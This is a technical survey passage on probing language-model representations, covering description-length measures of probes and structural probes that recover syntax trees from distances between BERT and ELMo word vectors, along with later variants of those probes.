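For a second baseline, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. They used Tenney and colleagues' edge-probing tasks. The table compares layer 1 of the trained and untrained networks with the word vectors alone on four of the seven tasks. It gives online code lengths in kilobits.

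| Property | Accuracy: words only | Untrained | Trained | Code: words only | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrase type | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependency label | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |

On part of speech, accuracy is 95.7% for the untrained network and 97.8% for the trained one, but the untrained network's code is 53% longer. Voita and Titov take this as evidence that codelength distinguishes the two networks where accuracy does not. The contrast is partly due to how accuracy is expressed, since the untrained network's lower score means nearly twice as many errors.

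They also report that context helps the untrained network at most half as much as the trained one. This is true of their compression score (the length of the uniform code divided by the codelength), but not of the number of bits saved. On part of speech, the untrained layers save 168 kilobits and the trained layer saves 270, so the untrained layers save 62% as much. Their improvement in accuracy is 68% of the trained layer's. For phrase types, the figures are 12% in bits and 16% in accuracy. On these two tasks, codelength and accuracy give similar estimates of how much training contributed.

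The result is different for coreference, where the probe decides whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The untrained layer gives slightly higher accuracy than the word vectors but a longer code, which means the task is harder to learn from that layer.

### How stable are the results?

Voita and Titov repeated the control-task comparison with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of the probes and higher on the real task for the two with the smallest hidden layers. The online code was shorter for the real task with all ten probes, at 163 to 173 kilobits compared with 275 to 438 for the control task.

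Those ranges also show that codelength varied a good deal for the control task. For the real task, both codelength and accuracy were stable, with accuracy staying between 93.5 and 93.7. Codelength adds a gap between the two tasks that is wide enough to remain despite that variation. Researchers who want to know only whether real labels are easier to learn than random ones can therefore skip the search for a good setting, but those who report the size of the gap still have to state which probe they used.

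They also trained the default probe from five random starting points. The accuracies of ELMo's two contextual layers were so close that which layer scored higher depended on the starting point, but their codelengths stayed well apart.

The two codes also agreed with each other, which surprised Voita and Titov because Blier and Ollivier had reported in 2018 that variational codes compress image labels much worse than online codes. Voita and Titov suspect that the difference comes from the particular variational method.

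### Codelength depends on the size of the dataset

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plots a probe's held-out loss against the number of training examples. An ordinary probing experiment measures the height of this curve at one dataset size, and mutual information corresponds to its height with unlimited data and a flexible enough probe. The online codelength is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset. If the curves for two representations cross, their ranking can change as the dataset grows.

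Their theoretical example has inputs of $d$ bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The two representations are the raw input and a copy of the label that is wrong, say, 10% of the time. A learner can use the noisy copy immediately, but its accuracy never improves. The raw input seems useless until the learner has seen $d$ independent examples and can solve for the relevant bits exactly. So the noisy copy has the shorter code on small datasets, and the raw input has the shorter code on large ones.

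The same happened with part-of-speech probes of ELMo. The code for layer 0 was 12% shorter than the code for layer 1 with 461 labelled words, but 76% longer with 474,838.

Dividing by the uniform code doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting compression score still depends on the number of labels. In the example with 1,000 labels, the scores are 4.6 for A and 2.7 for B. If Alice sends another 9,000 labels at 0.25 bits each, they become 10.3 and 9.0, although neither representation has changed. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), which studies sound features in several languages, is one of the studies that use this score to compare datasets of different sizes.

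Whitney and colleagues propose to fix the loss that counts as success instead of the amount of data. If $L(i)$ is the expected loss after training on $i$ examples and $\varepsilon$ is the chosen tolerance, the surplus description length is

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;L(i)-\varepsilon\big).$$

Surplus description length counts only the bits of loss above the tolerance, so it stops growing once the probe's loss reaches the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.25 bits, the surplus is 275 + 75 + 50 = 400 bits for A and 275 + 225 + 350 = 850 bits for B. A simpler measure, the $\varepsilon$ sample complexity, is the number of examples needed to reach the tolerance. At 0.25 bits it is 400 examples for both representations, so it doesn't capture how much faster A's loss fell before that point.

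If the data run out before the probe reaches the tolerance, the method gives a lower bound on the amount of data needed. With a tolerance of 0.1, the probe on ELMo's layer 1 needed 237,967 words, while the probe on layer 0 had not reached the tolerance after 474,838.

The researcher now has to choose the tolerance, and that choice can decide the ranking just as the dataset size did. A copy of the labels with 10% errors leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it easily ranks first at a tolerance of 0.5 bits but can never reach a tolerance of 0.1 bits. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the tolerance. They acknowledge that their measures still depend on the choice of probe and training procedure.

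### Blocks, priors and probe families

An exact online code would retrain the probe after every label. Researchers use blocks instead because, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains, retraining a neural network that often takes too much computation. Blocks that grow exponentially limit the error, because loss usually falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. But the choice of block sizes still affects the total code length. If Alice had trained a first probe on A after 50 labels, and it had encoded the next 50 at 1.5 bits each, her message would have been 75 bits shorter.

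*Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) compared training in blocks with continuous training that keeps revisiting earlier examples. With the same amount of compute, continuous training did better on image classification, and the paper's final codes were much shorter than those in earlier work. Published codelengths are therefore best read as upper bounds. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses continuous training to probe Chronos, a time-series forecasting model, for frequency information. It also checks that the probe fails to compress a control task.

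The length of the variational code depends on the prior. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) warns that a researcher can "hack" the prior to favour some probes over others. Widening the normal prior in the earlier example from a standard deviation of 1 to 100 lengthens the code for the precise weight from 6.1 to 12.6 bits. For 10,000 such weights that adds about 65 kilobits, which is more than many of the differences in code length between ELMo's layers.

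The online code needs no explicit prior, but the agreement between Alice and Bob has a similar effect. If they agreed to start from a probe already trained to tag parts of speech, the code would be short for any representation from which that probe could predict the tags.

Codelength also depends on the family of probes. For the XOR labels discussed under usable information, a linear probe never gets below 1 bit per label, while a probe with a hidden layer can approach 0. As the dataset grows, the codelength per label approaches the loss of the best probe in the family, if training finds it. The extra bits needed while the probe is learning then become a negligible share of the total, and codelength per label gives the same ranking as usable information.

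### Keeping accuracy and complexity apart

Description length is the number of bits needed to encode the probe plus the number needed to encode the labels. A probe with 100 bits for its weights and 300 for the labels therefore has the same description length as one with 250 for its weights and 150 for the labels. Pareto probing reports the probe's complexity and accuracy separately. A probe is Pareto-optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these optimal probes form a curve for each representation. The area under the curve, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises it in one number.

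Pimentel and colleagues measured probe complexity in several ways. For linear probes, they used the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). For probes of any kind, they shuffled the labels among individual occurrences of words, rather than among word types as in a control task, and measured how well the probe could memorise its training set.

In part-of-speech tagging for Basque, Finnish and Turkish, both vectors that only identify the word and fastText's context-free vectors beat multilingual BERT (2018) at every level of probe complexity, measured by the nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this odd result to the task, since looking up each word's tag in a dictionary gives the right answer for 72 to 87% of words in the five languages they studied.

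They therefore had the probes predict whole dependency trees. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for word identity. BERT also scored highest in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi fastText was slightly ahead, with 0.27 against BERT's 0.25. Pareto probing avoids setting a fixed trade-off between complexity and accuracy, but its results still depend on how one measures complexity, which Pimentel and colleagues call an open problem.

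### Bayesian evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, keep a single score but choose the probe separately for each representation. Their score is the Bayesian evidence, the probability that a probe gives to all the labels when its predictions are averaged over its prior:

$$p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})=\int p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n},\theta)\,\alpha(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

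A probe gives the labels a low probability if it is too simple to fit them, or if it is so flexible that it spreads its probability over many possible sets of labels.

Immer and colleagues note that for a probabilistic model, evidence and description length are equivalent. The chain rule of probability shows why:

$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p\big(y_i\mid x_{1:i},\,y_{1:i-1}\big).$$

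The right-hand side is the length of an online code with one label per block, in which Alice and Bob update their beliefs by Bayes' rule instead of retraining a network. The variational code with the same prior is longer by the KL divergence between $\beta$ and the exact posterior, so its length is an upper bound on the right-hand side.

In practice, Voita and Titov compare representations with one probe at a time, while Immer and colleagues choose a probe for each representation. They try linear probes and probes with one or two hidden layers, adjust the weight decay, and keep the probe with the highest evidence. Linear probes seldom had the highest evidence on tasks about words and dependency labels. With too little weight decay, a linear probe of BERT also overfit, doing much worse on new German words than on its training data.

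Over 28 tasks, random vectors never had higher evidence than trained representations. This is a weaker test than Voita and Titov's comparison with an untrained network, because Immer and colleagues drew a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, so the vectors held no information. Comparing trained representations with each other is more informative. Multilingual BERT was better than fastText for dependency labels in all six languages, but fastText was better for tense and for every word-level task in Turkish. Immer and colleagues attribute the Turkish result to fastText's use of word parts, which suits a language that builds words from many endings.

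### A use with newer language models

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) use an online code to test explanations that score each word in a prompt for its influence on the answer. In one example, a passage falsely places a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara, and the model may answer from the passage or from memory. A probe receives the five highest scores in the passage and predicts which source the model used. A short code means that the source is easy to identify from those scores.

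The study covered five models, the newest being Qwen2.5-7B, and four ways of computing the scores. Sun and colleagues estimated mutual information, and added codelength because mutual information estimates can overfit. The two measures showed similar trends, perhaps because the probe reads only five numbers and so has little to learn. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, masking words one by one removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the source, as estimated by mutual information. Two widely used methods, based on gradients and on attention weights, removed about 9%.

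### Epiplexity: structure and noise in data

The split between the cost of a model and the cost of the data also underlies epiplexity, a measure that Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026. It concerns an observer with limited computing time $T$. Among all programs $P$ that run within this time and assign probabilities to the data $X$, they take the one that gives the shortest total description:

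$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(X)\big]\Big\}.$$

The length of this program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that the observer can find. The second term, evaluated at $P^*$, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks like noise to the observer.

The split between entropy and epiplexity depends on the observer. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but an observer without its seed cannot predict the output in a reasonable time. For that observer, the output has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity.

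Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the models learned quickly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity was low. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

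Finzi and colleagues' simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area under a model's loss curve and above its final loss. Voita and Titov calculate the probe's share of an online code in the same way. Finzi and colleagues warn that this is only a heuristic, because the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound. Their more rigorous method counts the bits needed to guide a "student" model with examples generated by a "teacher". It usually gives estimates several times smaller, but takes 2 to 10 times as long.

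Description length and epiplexity share the same arithmetic, but description length compares models or representations for a given dataset, while epiplexity compares datasets for a given amount of computation. Finzi and colleagues define a version of epiplexity for labels given inputs, and the area method would assign 400 bits of structure to A's labels and 850 to B's. In probing, the higher figure means that the labels are harder to extract from B. Someone choosing training data would take it to mean that a model has more to learn, though Finzi and colleagues caution that what the model learns may not help with a particular task.

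## When is a syntax tree present in the distances between vectors?

Accuracy, usable information and description length all measure how well a probe predicts labels. Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the structural probe in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* to test instead whether the distances between word vectors match the dependency tree. They tested two networks, ELMo and BERT (both from 2018), which had learned from plain text without trees.

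Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an essay on the same work, explains why a language model might encode trees. "The chef who went to the store was out of food" contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has run out. A model that misses this will expect the wrong next sentence. In the dependency tree, "chef" is closer to "was" than "store" is, although "store" comes right before "was".

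### How the structural probe works

The probe consists of one matrix $B$, which turns a word's vector $h$ into a new vector $Bh$ with $k$ numbers. The squared distance between two words is then

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2.$$

Training adjusts $B$ to bring these values close to the tree distances $d_T$ for all pairs of words in all training sentences:

$$\min_B\;\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\,\Big|.$$

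Here $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. Dividing by $|s|^2$, the number of pairs, stops long sentences from dominating the sum.

In "The dog chased cats", the root is "chased". The words "dog" and "cats" depend on it, and "The" depends on "dog". Suppose $B$ puts "chased" at (0,0,0), "dog" at (1,0,0), "The" at (1,1,0) and "cats" at (0,0,1).

| Pair | Difference | Squared distance | Tree distance |
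|---|---|---|---|
| dog, chased | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| The, dog | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| cats, chased | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| The, chased | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| dog, cats | (1, 0, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| The, cats | (1, 1, −1) | 3 | 3 |

All six pairs match, so the loss for this sentence is zero. Real vectors also encode much information unrelated to syntax, and $B$ can discard it. For instance, if each vector had a fourth number for how common the word is, a column of zeros in $B$ would remove it.

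To recover a tree from the distances, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs of words from closest to farthest and keep each pair that isn't yet connected. In the example, this keeps the three pairs at distance 1, which are the edges of the true tree. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true edges recovered. If the probe had put "The" nearer to "chased" than to "dog", it would have recovered two of the three edges, for a UUAS of 67%.

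Distances are symmetric, so they don't show which of two connected words is the head. To find the head, Hewitt and Manning train a separate depth probe, with its own matrix, so that the squared length $\lVert Bh\rVert^2$ matches the number of edges between a word and the root. The shallower word of each connected pair is the head. In the example, the same positions happen to give the correct depths too, because "chased" is at the origin and the squared lengths of "dog", "The" and "cats" are 1, 2 and 1.

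### Why the distances are squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones, but left the reason to future work. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) explains it with a proof that plain distances cannot represent a tree with a branching point.

Their proof uses a star with three leaves, which is the shape of the tree for "greed can blind love". "Blind" is in the middle, at distance 1 from each of the other words, which are at distance 2 from each other. For plain distances to match these, "blind" must lie exactly halfway along the straight line from "greed" to "can", since otherwise the route through "blind" would be longer than 2. By the same argument, it must lie halfway between "greed" and "love". But then "can" and "love" are both at the point opposite "greed", so the distance between them is 0 instead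 of 2.

With squared distances the star is easy to build. "Blind" goes at the origin and the other words at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), so any two leaves have a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2. Coenen and colleagues show that the method works for any tree. It places the root at the origin and each dependent one unit from its head, in a direction perpendicular to all earlier steps. Two words at tree distance $m$ are then $m$ perpendicular unit steps apart, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared distance is $m$. They also prove that no power below 2 works for every tree. Powers above 2 do work, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the resulting geometry.

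A network would not have to coordinate these directions carefully. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a random step for each dependent gives approximately the right distances, as Coenen and colleagues point out. With 1,024 dimensions, four random steps typically give a squared distance within about 0.2 of the correct value, 4.

BERT's vectors match this ideal only roughly. Under a structural probe of BERT-large, the average squared length of an edge ranged from about 1.2 for some grammatical relations to 2.5 for others, when it should be 1 for all of them. Such errors don't necessarily change the recovered tree, because it depends only on the order of the distances.

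### Results on ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on the Penn Treebank. The correlations in the table measure how closely the predicted order of distances or depths matches the true order, and would be 1 if the orders were identical.

| Representation | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root identified (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
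| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| Average of word vectors, weighted by nearness | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained contextual layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The chain, which connects each word to the next, gets almost half the edges right. Adding a contextual layer with random weights to ELMo's word vectors raises the score to 59.8, mostly through simple departures from the chain. Training therefore accounts for at most 17 points of ELMo's score and 23 of BERT-large's. The baseline for finding the root is also high, since word vectors without context identify it in 54.3% of sentences, perhaps because the root is usually a verb.

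Hewitt and Manning's structural probe tests what they call an "extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge, in which the distance between every pair of words has to be right and one matrix has to work for all sentences. They acknowledge that a deep network trained on the same vectors would almost certainly recover more of the tree. On the same ELMo layer, Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe, which has more freedom, chose the right head for 89.0% of words, while the structural probe had a UUAS of 77.0. The two scores are not strictly comparable, and the bilinear probe could memorise a good deal. But the difference suggests that ELMo's vectors contain syntactic information that the structural probe's distances miss. A low UUAS is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks syntax, while a high one supports a specific claim about how its vectors are arranged.

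They also limited the number of dimensions $k$ that $B$ could use. Scores stopped improving at 64 to 128 dimensions for all three models, whose vectors have 768 or 1,024 numbers. An exact squared-distance embedding of a tree with $n$ words needs $n-1$ dimensions, so 64 are enough for any sentence of up to 65 words. That makes the result less surprising, but doesn't guarantee that the same 64-dimensional space would suit every sentence.

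### Structure beyond the tree in newer models

*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* trained structural probes with 64 dimensions on its 13 newer models and looked for patterns that the training trees could not have taught the probes. It compared 1,000 sets of three questions like these:

- Bare clause: "What did she see him eat?"
- Infinitival clause: "What did she expect him to eat?"
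- Finite clause: "What did she think he ate?"

The lower clause's subject ("him" or "he") is one edge from its verb in all three clause types. But the probe's distance between them was larger in the infinitival clause than in the bare clause, and smaller in the finite clause than in the bare clause, in most layers of every model. The differences were modest, roughly 5 to 20% of the distance. The extra word "to" might explain the larger distance, but word spacing can't explain the smaller one, because the subject and verb are adjacent in both the bare and the finite clause.

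The paper's explanation comes from phase theory, an account of grammar in which certain parts of a sentence close off once they are complete. A finite clause is one such part, and the paper proposes that closing off draws the clause's subject and verb together. The word forms also differ between the questions, which could affect the distances. To rule this out, the researchers changed vectors inside the models without changing the lower clause's words, and in 8 of the 13 models the distances shifted in the predicted directions. If the explanation is right, the distances reflect syntactic distinctions that the number of edges does not.

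### Separating rotation from scaling

Several later probes change one part of the original design. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, start from the fact that any matrix splits into three simpler ones:

$$B=U D V^{\top}.$$

$V^\top$ rotates the vectors (possibly with a reflection), $D$ stretches or shrinks each axis, and $U$ rotates the result. The last rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the probe can omit it. The orthogonal probe learns $V$ and $D$ separately. This adds no assumption about the geometry, because every structural probe has this form. It also lets researchers read from $D$ how much each axis matters and use one rotation for several tasks.

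On BERT-large the orthogonal probe recovered trees about as well as the standard one, with a UUAS of 82.5 against 82.3. To test how much the probes could memorise, Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained both on random trees and measured how well they fitted their training data. The orthogonal probe was somewhat less able to memorise. Its correlation was 0.22 with random distances and 0.14 with random depths, against 0.24 and 0.21 for the standard probe. A probe that could only rescale the original axes did far worse on real trees, with a distance correlation of 0.51 instead of 0.84, so individual numbers in BERT's vectors do not correspond to syntax.

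Sharing a rotation made it possible to compare syntax with word meaning. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns and verbs in a tree of categories, with "dog" below "animal". At layer 16 of BERT-large, the jointly trained probe used 126 axes for distances in the dependency tree and 131 for distances in WordNet, with no axis in common. But dependency distances shared 23 axes with distances between word positions. Limisiewicz and Mareček attribute this overlap to word order, which often reveals dependency edges.

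Depth needed far fewer axes than distance. When training penalised extra axes, a single axis gave a correlation of 0.82 with depth, while 14 axes gave only 0.75 for distance. Depth is just one number per word, whereas representing a branching tree takes many directions. Training distance and depth together also produced directed trees, in which 77.5% of words had the right head.

### A non-linear probe

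White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, question the assumption that the map should be linear. They replace the squared distance with several non-linear functions known as kernels, which add no trainable weights. Their most successful version uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$d_{\mathrm{RBF}}^2 = 2-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

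White and colleagues tested the RBF probe on multilingual BERT in Basque, English, Finnish, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. Its UUAS was higher than the linear probe's in all six languages, by 2.6 points in Basque to 8.4 in Tamil. In English it rose from 58.0 to 62.8. They infer that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly.

The RBF distance always increases with the linear distance, so for any given matrix $B$ both versions put the pairs of words in the same order and produce the same spanning tree. The better trees must therefore come from training, which finds a different $B$ when it uses the RBF formula.

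White and colleagues describe a feature of training that would explain this. The RBF formula's squared distance never exceeds 2 and is almost flat for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on close pairs, which decide the edges of the tree. The correlation with all tree distances, which also counts distant pairs, rose in three languages and fell in the other three. Training with the original objective may thus get some edges wrong in order to fit the long distances.

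White and colleagues also note that the RBF kernel resembles BERT's attention. If all the transformed vectors have the same length, the kernel is proportional to the exponential of a dot product, as attention weights are. They suggest that BERT may arrange its vectors so that attention can find syntactically close words, but the higher scores alone do not establish this.

### A probe in hyperbolic space

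In *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) measure distances in hyperbolic space instead of Euclidean space. The number of nodes in a full tree grows exponentially with its depth, but the volume of a ball in Euclidean space grows only as a power of its radius. In hyperbolic space, the volume grows exponentially with the radius, which leaves more room for a tree's outer branches.

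Their probe maps words into a Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1. A point at ordinary distance $r$ from the centre is at hyperbolic distance $2\tanh^{-1}(r)$ from it. This is 1.1 for $r=0.5$, 2.9 for $r=0.9$ and 5.3 for $r=0.99$, so the same ordinary step outwards covers more hyperbolic distance nearer the edge. Training then matches the squared hyperbolic distances between words to their distances in the tree.

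| Representation | UUAS, Euclidean probe | UUAS, hyperbolic probe |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 45.7 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 |

The hyperbolic probe used only 64 dimensions. Its advantage was largest for long sentences and for probes with few dimensions, and disappeared as Chen and colleagues reduced the curvature of the space to zero. They argue that the probe is more sensitive to syntax but not a better parser, because it scored no higher on the two baselines.

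Those baselines are easy because neither contains information about the surrounding words. A harder test would use the untrained contextual layer that scored 59.8 with the Euclidean probe. If the hyperbolic probe also raised that score, some of its advantage would come from its own ability to parse.

The argument about lack of room applies to plain distances. With squared distances and enough dimensions, the construction by Coenen and colleagues fits any tree exactly into Euclidean space, so hyperbolic space is not necessary for representing trees. Chen and colleagues show that their family of maps brings BERT's vectors closer to the treebank's trees than a linear map does. That may reflect BERT's own geometry, the greater flexibility of the probe, or both.

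### Adding labels and directions

A tree also records which word is the head and what kind of relation connects each pair. "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have trees of the same shape, and distances alone don't distinguish the subject from the object. Chi and colleagues suggested in 2020 that this information might be in the difference between two word vectors, a proposal that *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) recommends for further work.

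Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) built a probe on this idea in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*. Their polar probe keeps the structural probe's distance objective and adds one about angles. For each pair of connected words, it takes the difference $s=h_i-h_j$. Training pushes the cosine of the angle between two transformed differences, $Bs$ and $Bs'$, towards 1 if the relations have the same type and towards 0 otherwise. All subject edges should therefore be parallel to each other and perpendicular to all object edges.

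The probe labels a new edge with the relation type whose average direction best matches the edge's direction. If the edge points the opposite way from the average, the head is the word at the other end. The positions for "The dog chased cats" suit this method because the subject, object and determiner edges each run along their own axis.

But the polar probe cannot always meet both objectives exactly. In "big red ball", both adjectives depend on "ball" through the same relation. If both edges had length 1 and the same direction, "big" and "red" would be at the same point, although their tree distance is 2. Training has to balance the two objectives in such cases. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the polar probe still recovered unlabelled edges as well as the structural probe did.

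On a scale where 50% is chance, the angles separated relation types with a score of 95% for the polar probe, 74% for the structural probe and 80% for the original vectors without any probe. A polar probe trained on a network with random weights scored 50%, so the method does not create the separation by itself. The original vectors did better than the structural probe, perhaps because words with the same part of speech cluster together, and a probe trained only for distances can lose that information.

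The strictest score was the share of edges with both the correct head and the correct label. At layer 16, it was 70.2% for BERT-large and, for two models from 2023, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B. BERT may have an advantage over these two decoder-only models because its attention works in both directions. The best number of dimensions for Llama was about 128, close to the limit Hewitt and Manning found for distances alone. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) extends the approach from syntax to meaning.

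### An inner product without tree labels

All these probes need annotated trees. In mathematical terms, the structural probe uses them to learn an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths, angles and distances:

$$\langle h,h'\rangle_B=h^\top B^\top B\,h'.$$

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) derives an inner product from a language model's output layer instead. The model represents the preceding text as a vector $\lambda$ and each possible next word $y$ as a vector $\gamma(y)$, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\lambda^\top\gamma(y))$. The symmetry that Lee and Kondor used applies here too. Changing every $\gamma$ to $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the probabilities the same but can change the distances and angles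 between the word vectors. Training a model to predict words therefore gives no reason to think the Euclidean distance between its vectors is meaningful.

To choose an inner product, they require that concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular directions. English versus French and male versus female are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one such concept reveals nothing about its value on the other. These conditions leave a family of possible inner products, from which they pick the simplest:

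$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C=\gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma'.$$

The covariance matrix $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ describes how the vocabulary's vectors spread out. Its inverse shrinks the directions in which the vectors vary a lot and stretches the others. Park and colleagues call the inner product defined by this inverse a causal inner product.

They tested it on Llama-2-7B with 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". For 26 of them, the differences within the pairs pointed in a common direction. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions often made sense. For example, capitalisation was related to some of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns. Adding the male-to-female direction to the vector for "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen".

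The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they appear. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that they occur almost everywhere, including where the theory does not predict them. In high-dimensional spaces, unrelated directions look perpendicular under many inner products. With 4,096 dimensions, for example, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016.

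The structural probe does not require choosing an inner product in advance, because training can adjust $B$ to any such change of coordinates. But finding $B$ requires tree labels, and the resulting distances describe only syntax, while the causal inner product is meant to suit every concept in the vocabulary. Park and colleagues worked with the vectors at the model's output and left the intermediate layers, where structural probes do best, to future work, so their experiments do not show whether the causal inner product would reveal a tree.

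### How the tree builds up across layers

Hewitt and Manning scored each layer's tree as a whole. *Derivational Probing* (2025) splits the tree into parts to find out which appear first. In "The concert caused a major stir", the edges from "caused" to "concert" and "stir" form the main structure, and the other edges lie within the smaller phrases "The concert" and "a major stir".

The method trains a structural probe for each layer $\ell$, using a weighted average of the vectors from the bottom of the network up to that layer. It then calculates the UUAS, $S(\ell)$, for each part of the tree and summarises its growth as an "expected layer":

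$$E=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\big(S(\ell)-S(\ell-1)\big)}{S(L)-S(0)}.$$

Suppose a network has three layers and the UUAS rises from 40 at the bottom to 60, 75 and 80. The improvements are 20, 15 and 5 points, so the expected layer is (20 + 30 + 15)/40, or about 1.6. A later expected layer means that more of the improvement happens higher in the network.

The experiment used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. In BERT-base and BERT-large, the smaller phrases had lower expected layers than the main structure, so the tree seemed to build up from the bottom. In two sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model that reads from left to right, the smaller phrases and the main structure developed at about the same layers.

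The order in BERT might partly reflect how far apart the words are. Articles and adjectives are usually next to their nouns, while an object such as "stir" can be several words from its verb. If the lower layers mostly combine nearby words, short edges will appear first even if BERT doesn't build phrases. The paper also acknowledges that word meanings may help the probe. Tests with nonsense words could check this.

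A second experiment compared this timing with BERT's accuracy on subject-verb agreement. The models had to prefer sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" to versions with "avoids". Compared with each model's successes, the main structure tended to appear earlier when BERT-base failed and later when BERT-large failed. *Derivational Probing* suggests that there is a best time, between these extremes, for the main structure to form. But this conclusion rests on only 16 failures for BERT-base and 17 for BERT-large, out of 1,000 pairs.

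## Do structural probes detect syntax or something correlated with it?

A structural probe consists of one matrix, which researchers can train for different goals without adding weights. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) compares the structural probe with a simple parser, a program that predicts syntax trees. Both compute distances between words with a matrix $B$, and they differ only in their training loss.

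### A probe and a parser with the same weights

The structural probe's loss penalises every pair of words whose distance differs from their tree distance. The parser's loss compares whole trees:

$$\ell(B)=\sum_{(i,j)\in t} d_B(w_i,w_j)\;-\;\min_{t'}\sum_{(i,j)\in t'} d_B(w_i,w_j).$$

The first sum is the total edge length of the annotated tree $t$, and the second is that of the shortest tree $t'$ connecting the same words. The loss is zero when the annotated tree is the shortest one. Distances between words not joined by an edge in $t$ can take any value, as long as they are not so small that a wrong tree becomes shorter.

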